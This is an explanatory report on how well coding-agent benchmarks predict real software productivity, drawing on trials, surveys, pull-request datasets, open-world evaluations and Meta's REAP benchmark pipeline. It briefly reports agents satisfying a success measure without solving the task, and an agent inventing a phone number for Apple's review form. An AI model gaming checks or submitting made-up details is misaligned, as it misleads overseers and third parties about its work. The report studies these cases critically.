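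Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI would save 10% of the time on five of them and 60% on the other five. AI would save 35% overall, but if the developer submits only the first five, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%. Random assignment can't correct this, because the missing tasks are never randomized. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

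TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the public data and found that AI cut task time by 6% overall. On tasks where developers expected AI to save at least an hour, it cut time by 12%, compared with 5% on the rest. This fits METR's worry, since developers would be most reluctant to submit those tasks. When TFD assumed that half the data was missing and that the missing half resembled the most favourable results in the sample, the estimate rose to 20%, though TFD presents this as a rough exercise with assumptions that lean towards a large effect.

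Other problems are harder to correct for. Some developers ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long any one task had taken. Some said the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI. One completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

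### What technical workers report

A survey costs less than a trial and doesn't require participants to give up their AI tools. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

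METR distinguishes speed from value because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week. That is a large speedup, but the dashboard may add little to the project, and the researcher would not have built it without AI.

These numbers may well be too high. METR found respondents through GitHub, academic directories, social media and its own contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so enthusiasts may be heavily over-represented. Seven respondents reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the questions about value. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

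Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when developers in METR's first trial were working more slowly with AI. The survey covered different people and measured perceived value rather than time, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But the developers in the trial misjudged AI's effect on their own time by about 40 percentage points, and nothing suggests that survey respondents are better judges.

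### From more code to more software

Even if individual developers write code faster, their firm may not finish more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied this with data from Jellyfish, a company whose product tracks engineering teams' activity. The data cover 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and include about 300 million events, such as code changes, calendar entries and updates in Jira, a task-tracking program.

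Because firms adopted AI tools at different times, researchers can compare firms that have adopted them with firms that haven't yet. Suppose firms that adopt agents in June go from 100 pull requests a month to 140, while firms that haven't yet adopted them go from 100 to 115. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, or 25 pull requests a month. This method, which economists call a staggered difference-in-differences design, removes the effects of lasting differences between firms and of trends that affect them all.

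The estimate is right only if the adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same trend as the other firms'. It would be wrong if, for example, firms tended to buy agents just before a big product launch, when their output was about to rise anyway. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depends largely on how long legal approval, security checks and pilot projects take, which probably has little to do with a firm's growth. This is plausible, but nobody can observe what the adopters would have done without the tools.

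After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. Earlier assistants, which suggest code as a person types or answer questions in a chat, had raised them by 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the rise in commits was statistically significant. These averages cover whole firms, including engineers who rarely used the tools, so the effect on regular users could be larger.

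Finished work rose much less. Chen and Stratton counted Jira issues, which firms close once the code is in use, and Jira epics, which cover whole projects or features. Both increased slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were not statistically significant, and the estimates rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. To check whether firms were closing fewer but bigger issues, the researchers also predicted how long each issue would take an engineer, and they found no sign that issues had grown.

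Code review seems to be the bottleneck. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and received more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers had more code to read, and the code may also have needed more correction. A gain of up to 12% could still be worth a lot to a firm. Reviews may also get faster as firms reorganise or give some of the work to AI.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. The study matched developers who took up AI tools with similar ones who hadn't. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. But developers published only 30% more releases, according to Eastwood's summary of the study (*AI boosts worker productivity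 — but does that translate to final outputs?*). The release figure excludes agents that work alone, because they can't publish software directly, so it is probably fairer to compare it with the 140% increase in commits. App stores also gained new apps without a matching rise in downloads or reviews.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number describes how easily one input can replace another, and a value well below 1 means not easily. If the two inputs have equal weight, the standard formula for such a process is:

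output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the AI and human inputs both start at one unit, doubling the AI input raises output by 21%. An unlimited supply of AI would raise it by only 26%, because the human input stays the same. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but similar weights would give the same pattern. A benchmark could therefore predict perfectly how well an agent writes code and still be little help in predicting how much software a firm will release.

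### How often projects accept agents' pull requests

The largest public record of agents' work is AIDev, a dataset of GitHub pull requests. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) collected 456,535 pull requests that five agents had opened in 61,453 repositories before late June 2025. They identified the agents from traces such as account names, branch names and the line that Claude Code adds to its commits. A later version of the dataset has 932,791 pull requests (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026, *AIDev*).

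Li and colleagues report that projects accepted 35% of pull requests from GitHub Copilot, 49% from Cognition's Devin and 64% from OpenAI's Codex. These rates come from a subset of 7,122 pull requests in 856 repositories with at least 500 stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), although Gorinova and colleagues attribute the range to the whole dataset. A breakdown in Li and colleagues' paper gives slightly different rates and shows how many pull requests the projects had rejected. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from that breakdown.

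| Opened by | Accepted (%) | Rejected (%) | Neither (%) | Accepted, of those decided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.8 | 16.1 | 7.1 | 83 |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3 | 21.3 | 13.4 | 75 |
| Claude Code | 52.5 | 32.7 | 14.8 | 62 |
| Cursor | 51.4 | 21.5 | 27.1 | 71 |
| Devin | 48.9 | 48.4 | 2.7 | 50 |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2 | 32.1 | 29.7 | 54 |

Almost 30% of Copilot's pull requests had neither outcome when data collection ended, presumably because they were still open. Excluding such pull requests raises Copilot's rate from 38% to 54% and moves it ahead of Devin. Agents do worse than humans with or without these pull requests. The rates for Cursor and Claude Code are based on only 144 and 101 pull requests, so their order means little.

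Acceptance rates also depend on which repositories and dates a researcher includes. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) used a later version of AIDev, lowered the repository threshold to 100 stars and filtered the data differently. Rates in that sample ranged from 61.6% for Devin to 77.9% for Codex, with Copilot at 68.0%. Some of the rise may reflect better agents or pull requests that had since been merged, but a rate that moves by 30 points between two samples from the same source isn't a stable property of an agent.

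### Why acceptance rates and benchmark scores don't compare

Li and colleagues treat the shortfall from SWE-bench Verified scores as a gap between benchmark and real-world performance. Such a gap probably exists, but subtracting one figure from the other doesn't measure it.

Tasks in real projects differ from those in benchmarks. Documentation made up 21.3% of Codex's pull requests in popular repositories, and projects accepted 88.6% of those, but SWE-bench Verified has almost no documentation tasks. Changing the mix of tasks would change the acceptance rate even if the agent stayed the same.

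Developers also choose which attempts to submit, and how selective they can be depends on the product. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) explains that pull requests made with Codex, Cursor and Claude Code come from the developer's own account, so the developer can discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it. Copilot opens its pull request before finishing the work, so its failed attempts remain visible. This difference alone could make Copilot look worse than an equally good rival.

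Developers may also repair the code before submitting it. In SWE-chat, about 40% of the lines that agents wrote never reached a commit. A merged pull request can therefore include a lot of human work, whereas a benchmark grades only the agent's code.

These habits can greatly change an agent's acceptance rate. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks correctly, so it would score 50% on a benchmark of those tasks. One developer discards 30 of the failed attempts, repairs ten by hand and submits the last ten without noticing the faults. The project merges all but the ten faulty ones of the resulting 70 pull requests, for an acceptance rate of 86%. Another developer lets the agent submit everything. The project rejects the 50 failures and 15 working changes that it doesn't want, for an acceptance rate of 35%.

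"Accepted" may not mean that someone else approved the code. In the popular repositories, 58.2% of agents' pull requests and 75.3% of humans' had no explicit review. Projects merged half of the accepted Codex pull requests within 18 minutes. In the later and larger subset of AIDev, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* reports that 39.7% of agents' pull requests received a review or comment from another account. METR's maintainer study avoids most of these problems because maintainers reviewed the same patches that the tests had graded, but they did so outside a real work setting.

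Comparing two models by their acceptance rates is also risky, because different people use them on different projects. Hua pooled 8,686 pull requests from July and August 2026 that named either Claude Fable 5 or the lower-scoring Claude Opus 4.8. Projects had merged 91.7% of those naming Opus 4.8 and 89.2% of those naming Fable 5, a statistically significant difference. When Hua compared only pull requests by the same developer in the same repository, Opus 4.8's lead shrank from 2.5 points to 0.9 and could easily have been chance.

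### Do higher-scoring models do better at work?

Very few published studies compare several coding agents' benchmark scores with their results in real software work. Hua's study appears to be the only one that relates benchmark gains to results on tasks developers chose themselves, but it covers models from one company and looks mainly at merges. No study in this literature relates several agents' scores to time saved, a firm's output or code quality over months.

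Hua's study centers on a 19-day suspension of Fable 5. A US export control directive cut off access on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release. Most of its users fell back on Opus 4.8, which scored 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with Fable 5's 80.0%. Hua followed 297 of these developers before, during and after the suspension and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Because the government set the dates, developers weren't choosing a model to suit the task.

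With access to Fable 5, the share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher. Hua reads this as a sign that the benchmark gain didn't carry over, but a gain that carried over in full would produce about the same rise. Fable 5 failed 20.0% of the benchmark's tasks and Opus 4.8 failed 30.8%, a reduction of about 35%. Before Fable 5's release, about 7.3% of these developers' pull requests went unmerged. Removing 35% of those would raise the merge rate by 2.6 points. But access raised the share of pull requests that named Fable 5 by only 54 points on average, so the expected rise is 0.54 × 2.6, or 1.4 points. Because the interval includes both zero and 1.4 points, the suspension can't show whether the benchmark gain carried over.

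Five ordinary upgrades provide a tighter test. Hua compared 1,208 developers' pull requests in the week before and the week after they switched to a newer Claude model. The merge rate changed by −0.9 percentage points (−1.9 to +0.2). About 5% of pull requests had gone unmerged, so merging a fifth of those would have raised the rate by one point, which is above the interval's upper limit. The evidence is weaker when Hua subtracts the change among developers who didn't switch, because the least precise version of that comparison allows a gain of up to 2.5 points. Some pull requests also go unmerged for reasons no model could fix, such as a change of plan.

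Results on automated checks had more room to improve. At least one check failed in 19% of the pull requests that ran tests, builds or similar checks. Removing a third of these failures would have lowered the rate by about six points. The measured change was an increase of 0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0), so a drop of that size is very unlikely. Unreliable tests or a broken server can also cause failures, but this result is the strongest sign in the study that higher scores did not bring better work.

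The results on output and quality are much less informative. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, but the interval runs from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more, so a useful gain remains possible. Only 17 of 5,878 merged pull requests in the suspension group were reverted within 30 days, too few to compare models. Hua also could not see bugs that someone fixed without reverting the change.

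A merge in this study mostly shows that a developer considered the work finished. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the person who opened them and 90% had no approval from anyone else. If a better model writes code that other people find easier to accept, these data would largely not show it.

Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents tasks that the older model could already do. If so, the extra problems that a new model solves on SWE-bench Pro would rarely come up in practice, and the benchmark could be accurate about hard tasks but irrelevant to the work developers delegate. Pull request descriptions did not get longer or mention more files after the upgrades, which supports this explanation. But one week is a short time to learn that a new model can be trusted with harder work. The data would not show a benefit that appeared after two months, as developers became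 more ambitious.

There is more evidence about tools other than agents. *Copilot Arena* (2025) ranked ten models by which of two suggested completions developers picked in their own editors. That ranking correlated at 0.1 or less with most of the fixed benchmarks tested, and at 0.62 with a ranking based on people's votes on chatbots' coding answers. But with at most ten models to compare, a benchmark with a true correlation of 0.6 could show 0.1 or less by chance.

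*CodeReviewBench* (2026) scores code review tools on 50 pull requests with expert answers and tracks how developers respond to the tools' comments on more than 500,000 live pull requests. The benchmark and live rankings agreed fairly well on precision, the share of a tool's comments that are worthwhile, with a correlation of 0.69. The rankings by F1, which combines precision with the share of real problems a tool finds, were unrelated (−0.05). So the same benchmark may predict one field outcome but not another for the same tools.

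Companies can run better tests than outsiders because they can assign models to users at random. Microsoft does this for the suggestions that GitHub Copilot shows as people type, and *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that its offline benchmarks "do not perfectly predict online outcomes". When the editor stopped showing suggestions again after a user had ignored them, the number of suggestions each user dismissed fell by 22.4%. A benchmark of the model alone could not have predicted this improvement, because the model had not changed.

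Experiments with assigned tasks give a somewhat more favourable picture of model progress. In *The RealHumanEval* (2024), 243 programmers worked with models whose benchmark scores differed widely, and productivity gains were not proportional to score gains. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) found that professionals finished consulting, data analysis and management tasks about 8% faster for each year of model progress, according to Hua. Those tasks involve little software development. Because the researchers chose them, participants couldn't keep to work that an older model already handled well.

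## When do benchmarks understate what agents can do?

Most of the problems covered so far make benchmark scores higher than an agent's success rate at work, but others make scores too low. For example, an agent that can't get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, fails the task even if it could have done the rest well. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that benchmarks can both overstate and understate progress.

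Benchmarks can overstate or understate what agents can do, largely because of how they work. AI companies can train models on precisely described, automatically checked tasks, so models may improve faster on benchmarks than on messier work. But a benchmark also has to run dozens or hundreds of tasks at a reasonable cost and without human help, which limits what an agent can show.

### What keeps scores down

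Large tasks are expensive. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 to have Claude write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. At that price, a benchmark of 500 tasks would cost $10 million for one model and one attempt per task. Benchmark builders choose much smaller tasks, so benchmark scores don't measure what an agent would achieve with a budget like Carlini's.

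Time limits have a similar effect. Neither CAIS's 100 minutes per task nor Terminal-Bench's eight hours is long enough for a job that runs for a week or includes waiting for someone's approval.

Agents taking a benchmark also get no help when they are stuck. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment by Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators, who asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents failed and found ways to satisfy the success measure without solving the problem. Claude Code succeeded when a person guided it, and the network could carry out multi-step calculations that had not appeared in its training. A benchmark would have recorded only the failures, though some of the credit for the later success belongs to the person.

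Broken tasks and badly matched harnesses also lower scores, as does grading a single attempt when the question is what an agent can do at its best. If an agent completes a task in 5% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. A developer who needs a dependable tool should care about the 5%, while spammers who can discard failures, and anyone trying to stop them, should care about the 92%.

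### When a test is too easy

A benchmark can't measure ability beyond its hardest tasks. For example, METR's estimate of a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, is precise only if METR's suite includes plenty of tasks that the model fails.

In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated that Opus 4.5's successor, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by then she already thought her forecast was much too low.

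METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the model might barely have improved on its predecessor or might already have passed the top of Cotra's range for December. METR's suite had few tasks long enough to narrow that interval, and for many of those METR had guessed the human completion time instead of measuring it. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

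Harder tasks would help, but they take more time and money to create. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) declares the usual benchmark design obsolete. Such benchmarks use text-only problems that experts can solve in several hours and whose answers are easy to grade. The paper recommends giving up at least one of those features, for example by accepting answers that are hard to grade.

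### How an open-world evaluation works

Kapoor and colleagues use the term "open-world evaluation" for a test in which researchers give an agent one or a few long, messy tasks and closely study what it does. Each task would usually take a person days or weeks, and the agent works in the real world instead of a sealed test environment. People can step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Afterwards, researchers read the logs of its actions to find out how it succeeded or failed.

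These criteria are loose. Carlini's compiler project counts as an open-world evaluation even though Claude worked in an isolated environment, because it was a single long project with some human intervention and a qualitative assessment at the end.

Kapoor and colleagues belong to CRUX, a group of 17 researchers from universities, government, companies and non-profits that plans to run such evaluations regularly. For their first, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They expected it to be able to write the code, but wanted to know whether it could also handle signing certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and a review by Apple's staff, none of which SWE-bench tests.

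The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness for long-running work. It had wide control of a virtual Mac, along with GitHub, Gmail and Apple developer accounts. The researchers told it that this was an evaluation and that they would count unnecessary requests for help. They argue that knowing about the test matters less when testing ability than when testing good behaviour, because an agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so either way.

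The agent took 45 minutes to write a breathing exercise app, put a privacy policy online, fill in Apple's forms and submit the app for review. Apple approved it ten days later without objections, so the experiment didn't test how the agent would respond to a reviewer's criticism.

### What the app cost, and who helped

Kapoor and colleagues put the total cost of developing and publishing the app at about $1,000. Building and submitting it cost only about $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to check every five minutes whether Apple had replied.

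| Stage | Time | AI cost |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up the agent beforehand | 8 hours of staff time | about $50 |
| Building and submitting the app | 45 minutes | about $25 |
| Waiting for Apple's decision | 10 days | about $975 |

The monitoring cost reflects the setup more than the difficulty of the task. OpenClaw normally wakes an agent every 30 minutes. If the cost depended only on the number of checks, that setting would have reduced it from $975 to about $160. Partway through, the agent also began, on its own, to hand the checks to helper agents that didn't carry the whole history, and its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days would have cost $8,400.

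People intervened five times. Four were due to Apple's requirements or to flaws in the experiment, such as a harness crash and a login step that Apple deliberately prevents software from completing. The fifth, which was avoidable, happened because the agent couldn't find login details the researchers had already given it.

The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for a real one. The researchers didn't notice until a later check, and Apple approved the app anyway. The finished app works, but its sound switch does nothing, and one picture in its App Store listing has obvious formatting errors.

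A closed-world version of this task could have understated or overstated what the agent can do. With nobody to help, the agent might have failed because of the lost login details or Apple's security step. If it had got past them, a test that checked only whether the app was published would have missed the invented phone number and the broken switch.

The $25 cost matters most to Apple, because someone who had set up an agent once could submit many apps at a low price each. Kapoor and colleagues warned the company of this roughly a month before publishing their results.

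### Two very large rewrites

Engineers have also used agents on working software, in projects far larger than the tasks in any benchmark in general use. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, which is about 5,000 times the size of the average reference patch in SWE-bench Pro. One engineer supervising Claude completed the port in 11 days.

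GitHub rewrote the software that runs its Copilot agent in Rust, producing more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* by Engineer's Codex (November 2026). One engineer, backed by a team, did most of the work with AI agents. The engineer estimated that the AI cost about $120,000, or roughly 15 cents a line, and that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

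In both cases a working program already existed, so it was much clearer what the software should do than it is for most new software. Anyone unsure how the new version should handle an input can run the old one. Existing tests can also show the correct behavior, provided they check what the program does and don't depend on the language it is written in. An agent can use both to find its mistakes, thousands of times if necessary, without asking anyone what the users want.

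A smaller project shows how much such work can depend on what people built earlier. In February 2026, an engineer at Cloudflare used Claude to reimplement Next.js, a popular toolkit for building websites, on top of another tool, Vite. Cloudflare advertised 94% coverage of Next.js for $1,100 in AI costs. Kapoor and colleagues recount that people who later analyzed the project found lasting security weaknesses and doubted that the result would carry over to other kinds of software, because it relied heavily on tests and infrastructure people had already written for Next.js and Vite.

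An old program also leaves some things undecided, such as how to organise the new code so that people can maintain it. The rewrites are therefore good evidence that benchmarks understate how large a well-specified job agents can finish, but much weaker evidence about work where someone first has to decide what to build.

Kirgis and colleagues tested work of that second kind in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that other researchers had already investigated but not published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate a failure rate, and researchers can be harsh judges of work on their own subject. Still, the contrast with the rewrites fits the idea that agents are better at handling large amounts of engineering than at judging whether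 research is sound.

### How much does one success prove?

One success shows that an agent can do a task under the conditions of the test, but it is weak evidence of how often the agent would succeed. An agent that publishes an app in only one of 20 attempts would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on the first. CRUX ran the full task once, after two rehearsals that stopped before Apple's submission process.

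Publicity makes the problem worse. If ten teams each tried a port with a one-in-five chance of success, there would be an 89% chance that at least one succeeded, and the teams that failed would have less reason to write about it. Those who publicise successes also often have a commercial interest in them. For example, GitHub sells Copilot, and Anthropic owns Bun. Engineers also choose to give agents the projects that look likely to work.

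People can disagree about what counts as success. Carlini's compiler could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but users complained that it failed on "hello world", the tiny program most beginners write first. In January 2026, hundreds of agents coordinated by Wilson Lin at Cursor wrote a web browser in a week. It had more than a million lines of code and could display simple websites, but was far from ready for the public. Kapoor and colleagues think people argued about these projects partly because neither came with a clear statement of what it was measuring. Both were impressive as tests of long, productive work, but much less impressive as finished products.

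Evaluators who read the logs still have to use judgement. A long task can produce hundreds of millions of tokens of logs, more than anyone can read, and deciding whether the work is good may take an expert. When people have helped the agent, evaluators also have to decide how much of the result to credit to it. Nobody can repeat the test exactly, because the internet and Apple's rules keep changing.

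For these reasons, Kapoor and colleagues say open-world evaluations are not useful for ranking models. They want evaluators to state in advance what help they will allow, record every intervention, report costs and publish the logs. With that information, readers can at least judge what the agent did.

### Why safety decisions need an upper bound

A company choosing a coding tool mainly wants to know how an agent usually performs. A safety team may have to decide whether a model is unable to do something, such as carry out AI research without people. A low benchmark score is evidence of inability only if the test gave the model enough time, money and help to show what it could do.

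High scores can also make a test less useful. Anthropic had used certain tests to help rule out a higher danger level for earlier models. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests, so the company asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and they said it could not.

Such surveys are a weak substitute for measurement. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report also cited a staff survey, and METR (2026) concluded in its review of the report that the answers gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the way the survey framed them. METR's own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

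Anthropic's next report raised a similar problem. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But it thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning, in which case the warning came late.

Open-world evaluations can only partly solve this problem. One successful run is enough to disprove a claim that an agent can't do a dangerous task. But an agent that fails might still succeed with another harness, a larger budget or a little human help, so even a careful open-world evaluation doesn't give a safety team a true upper bound on what the agent can do.

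### METR's findings in November 2026

On 5 November, METR published an eleven-week study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

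The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. On this index, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation METR offers is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would exaggerate the progress of later ones. For example, if the true scores of an older and a newer model were 100 and 110, but the older model was measured at 95, the apparent gain would be 15 points instead of 10.

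Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence could be read in several ways. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that many of the tasks had clear answers, so the finding may not apply to more complex work. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own finding that AI progress has accelerated. The three measures that showed a speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and companies can easily train models to do better.

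In its update of 20 November, METR tried to address both the ceiling and the reliance on checkable tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The new suite adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

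The longer tasks should help tell strong models apart, although METR had to estimate how long a person would take to complete them. The judgement tasks show why a longer time horizon on coding doesn't establish that a model can run a research project.

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks overstatement is the bigger problem. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he estimated time horizons from models' benchmark scores and compared them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. By the OpenAI ratio, a model with an estimated time horizon of 33 hours would manage tasks of about one hour at OpenAI.

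That gap is large, but it doesn't contradict the rewrites. Naam's comparison concerns what agents do reliably across a company's everyday research, whereas the rewrites show what they can finish when the target is clear and an engineer is supervising. The same agents' success can also vary widely between tasks within one company. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's finding that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Automated tests can usually check inference code, so a lack of such tests probably isn't the only reason agents fall short at work.

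## Can benchmarks be built from real work?

Agents can do well on one kind of task and badly on another within a single company, so a company may want a benchmark made from its own work. It can build one, called a production-derived benchmark, from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. These records include a real request, the code the developer was working on, and the change the developer kept. But a program can't grade most recorded work unless it is changed first, and the changes remove much of what made the work realistic.

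### From a prompt to a graded task

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that automatically builds benchmarks from sessions at Meta. The company could instead compare agents by giving each to a different group of developers, but that takes weeks, and a bad agent disrupts their work.

Suppose a developer at Meta asked an agent to fix `next_slot`, a booking function that crashes when the day is full, and then merged the agent's change. REAP would turn the session into a task in five steps:

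1. Match the prompt to the change. Meta's coding assistant logs which of its code the developer accepted and kept, so the pipeline can link the conversation to the merged change. It drops any change that came from more than one conversation.
2. Filter the prompts. A language model sorts each prompt into one of 17 types and removes those that tests can't grade, such as requests to explain code. Other rules remove automated messages, as well as prompts that give the merged change's ID number, because an agent could use the number to look up the answer.
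3. Undo the change. The pipeline takes the fix out of the current codebase and leaves everything else alone. If later changes conflict with the removal, it drops the task.
4. Find relevant tests. A build service suggests tests that the change might affect. An agent then reads them and keeps the ones that depend on the changed code.
5. Rerun the tests. Each remaining test runs three times on the code without the fix. It becomes a fail-to-pass test only if it fails the third time, and not because of a known infrastructure problem.

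The agent being tested then gets the developer's exact words and the code without the fix.

The pipeline counts only the third run of each test. The first two runs warm up Meta's build system, which often fails on a first attempt for reasons unrelated to the code. An unstable test can still be selected if it happens to fail on the third run. The pipeline also doesn't rerun the tests with the fix in place, because it uses only tests that last passed on the main codebase.

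An earlier version of the pipeline ran every suggested test once and checked relevance afterwards. Some tests failed because of timeouts or crashes and later passed for agents that had changed nothing, which inflated the scores. Checking relevance first leaves few enough tests to run each one three times, and it also yielded 132 tasks instead of 108.

Two of the researchers checked the pipeline's language-model steps by hand. The pipeline's answers matched their joint verdict on 87% of 100 prompts and 86% of 50 tests. Before discussing their answers, the two had agreed with each other on 85% of the prompts but only 70% of the tests, so people also find it hard to decide whether a test is relevant.

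### Why the tasks expire

SWE-bench's builders could restore a project to its state on a past date. That doesn't work at Meta, which keeps its code in a monorepo, one huge repository shared by many teams. Its code-search tools cover only the current version. Compilers and other programs expire after 30 to 365 days, and the indexes that the build system needs last for days or weeks. An agent placed in last year's code would lack most of the tools that developers had then.

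For this reason, REAP undoes each change in today's code. But developers keep editing the same files, so each month REAP can cleanly undo fewer of the old changes, and Meta has to keep adding new tasks. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen SWE-bench once. Repeating that for every new batch of tasks would be impractical, so REAP relies on language models to screen them.

New tasks are more recent than the models' training data, but using them means that scores from different months come from different tasks. A team choosing between two models today can still compare them, since both attempt the same set. A forecaster tracking progress over a year would have to use the tasks that stayed in the benchmark from one version to the next.

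### What Harvest measured

Harvest, the benchmark REAP produced, has 132 tasks. The most common language is Hack, which Meta developed, followed by Python, C++ and Kotlin. Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and new features are the most common types of task, but no type makes up more than a quarter of the total. Bug fixes are less common than in SWE-bench. Half of the reference changes are 39 lines or shorter. At least half of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, so an incomplete solution could sometimes pass.

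Developers assume a lot of inside knowledge in the prompts. They use internal names without explaining them, or tell the agent to copy an existing example. One developer asks the agent to find every use of `anonymizedType` and add a new type in the same way as an old one.

Jha and colleagues ran five models three times each, and solve rates ranged from 42.9% to 58.2%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within about a point of it, which is too close to rank the three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind.

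The study also compared two harnesses, and the one with about three times as many tools, including better code navigation, consistently scored higher. Context files, in which developers record a project's conventions and tools, raised the simpler harness's solve rate by 6.4 percentage points but made its runs about 32% slower. In the richer harness they didn't help and sometimes hurt slightly, perhaps because they repeated what its tools already provided. Meta couldn't have learned from a public benchmark whether its own context files were worth loading.

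Harvest's scores may still be a poor guide to how well developers at Meta do with each model, because Jha and colleagues didn't compare the scores with results from everyday use.

### What the filters remove

Roughly 1% or fewer of the tens of thousands of merged changes that entered the pipeline became tasks. The pipeline removed requests about documentation, explanations and the look of a user interface. Vague requests also tended to drop out, along with work that developers never merged and changes with no suitable test. Jha and colleagues included only single-turn sessions, in which the developer sent one prompt and gave no further feedback. They acknowledge that the remaining tasks are probably cleaner and better specified than the average request.

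A benchmark built from real use can therefore still be closed-world. Harvest keeps the developers' wording and the company's code, but the agent cannot ask questions, submits once, and passes or fails by automated tests. Users in SWE-chat pushed back after about 46% of prompts, and Harvest contains no sessions with such pushback.

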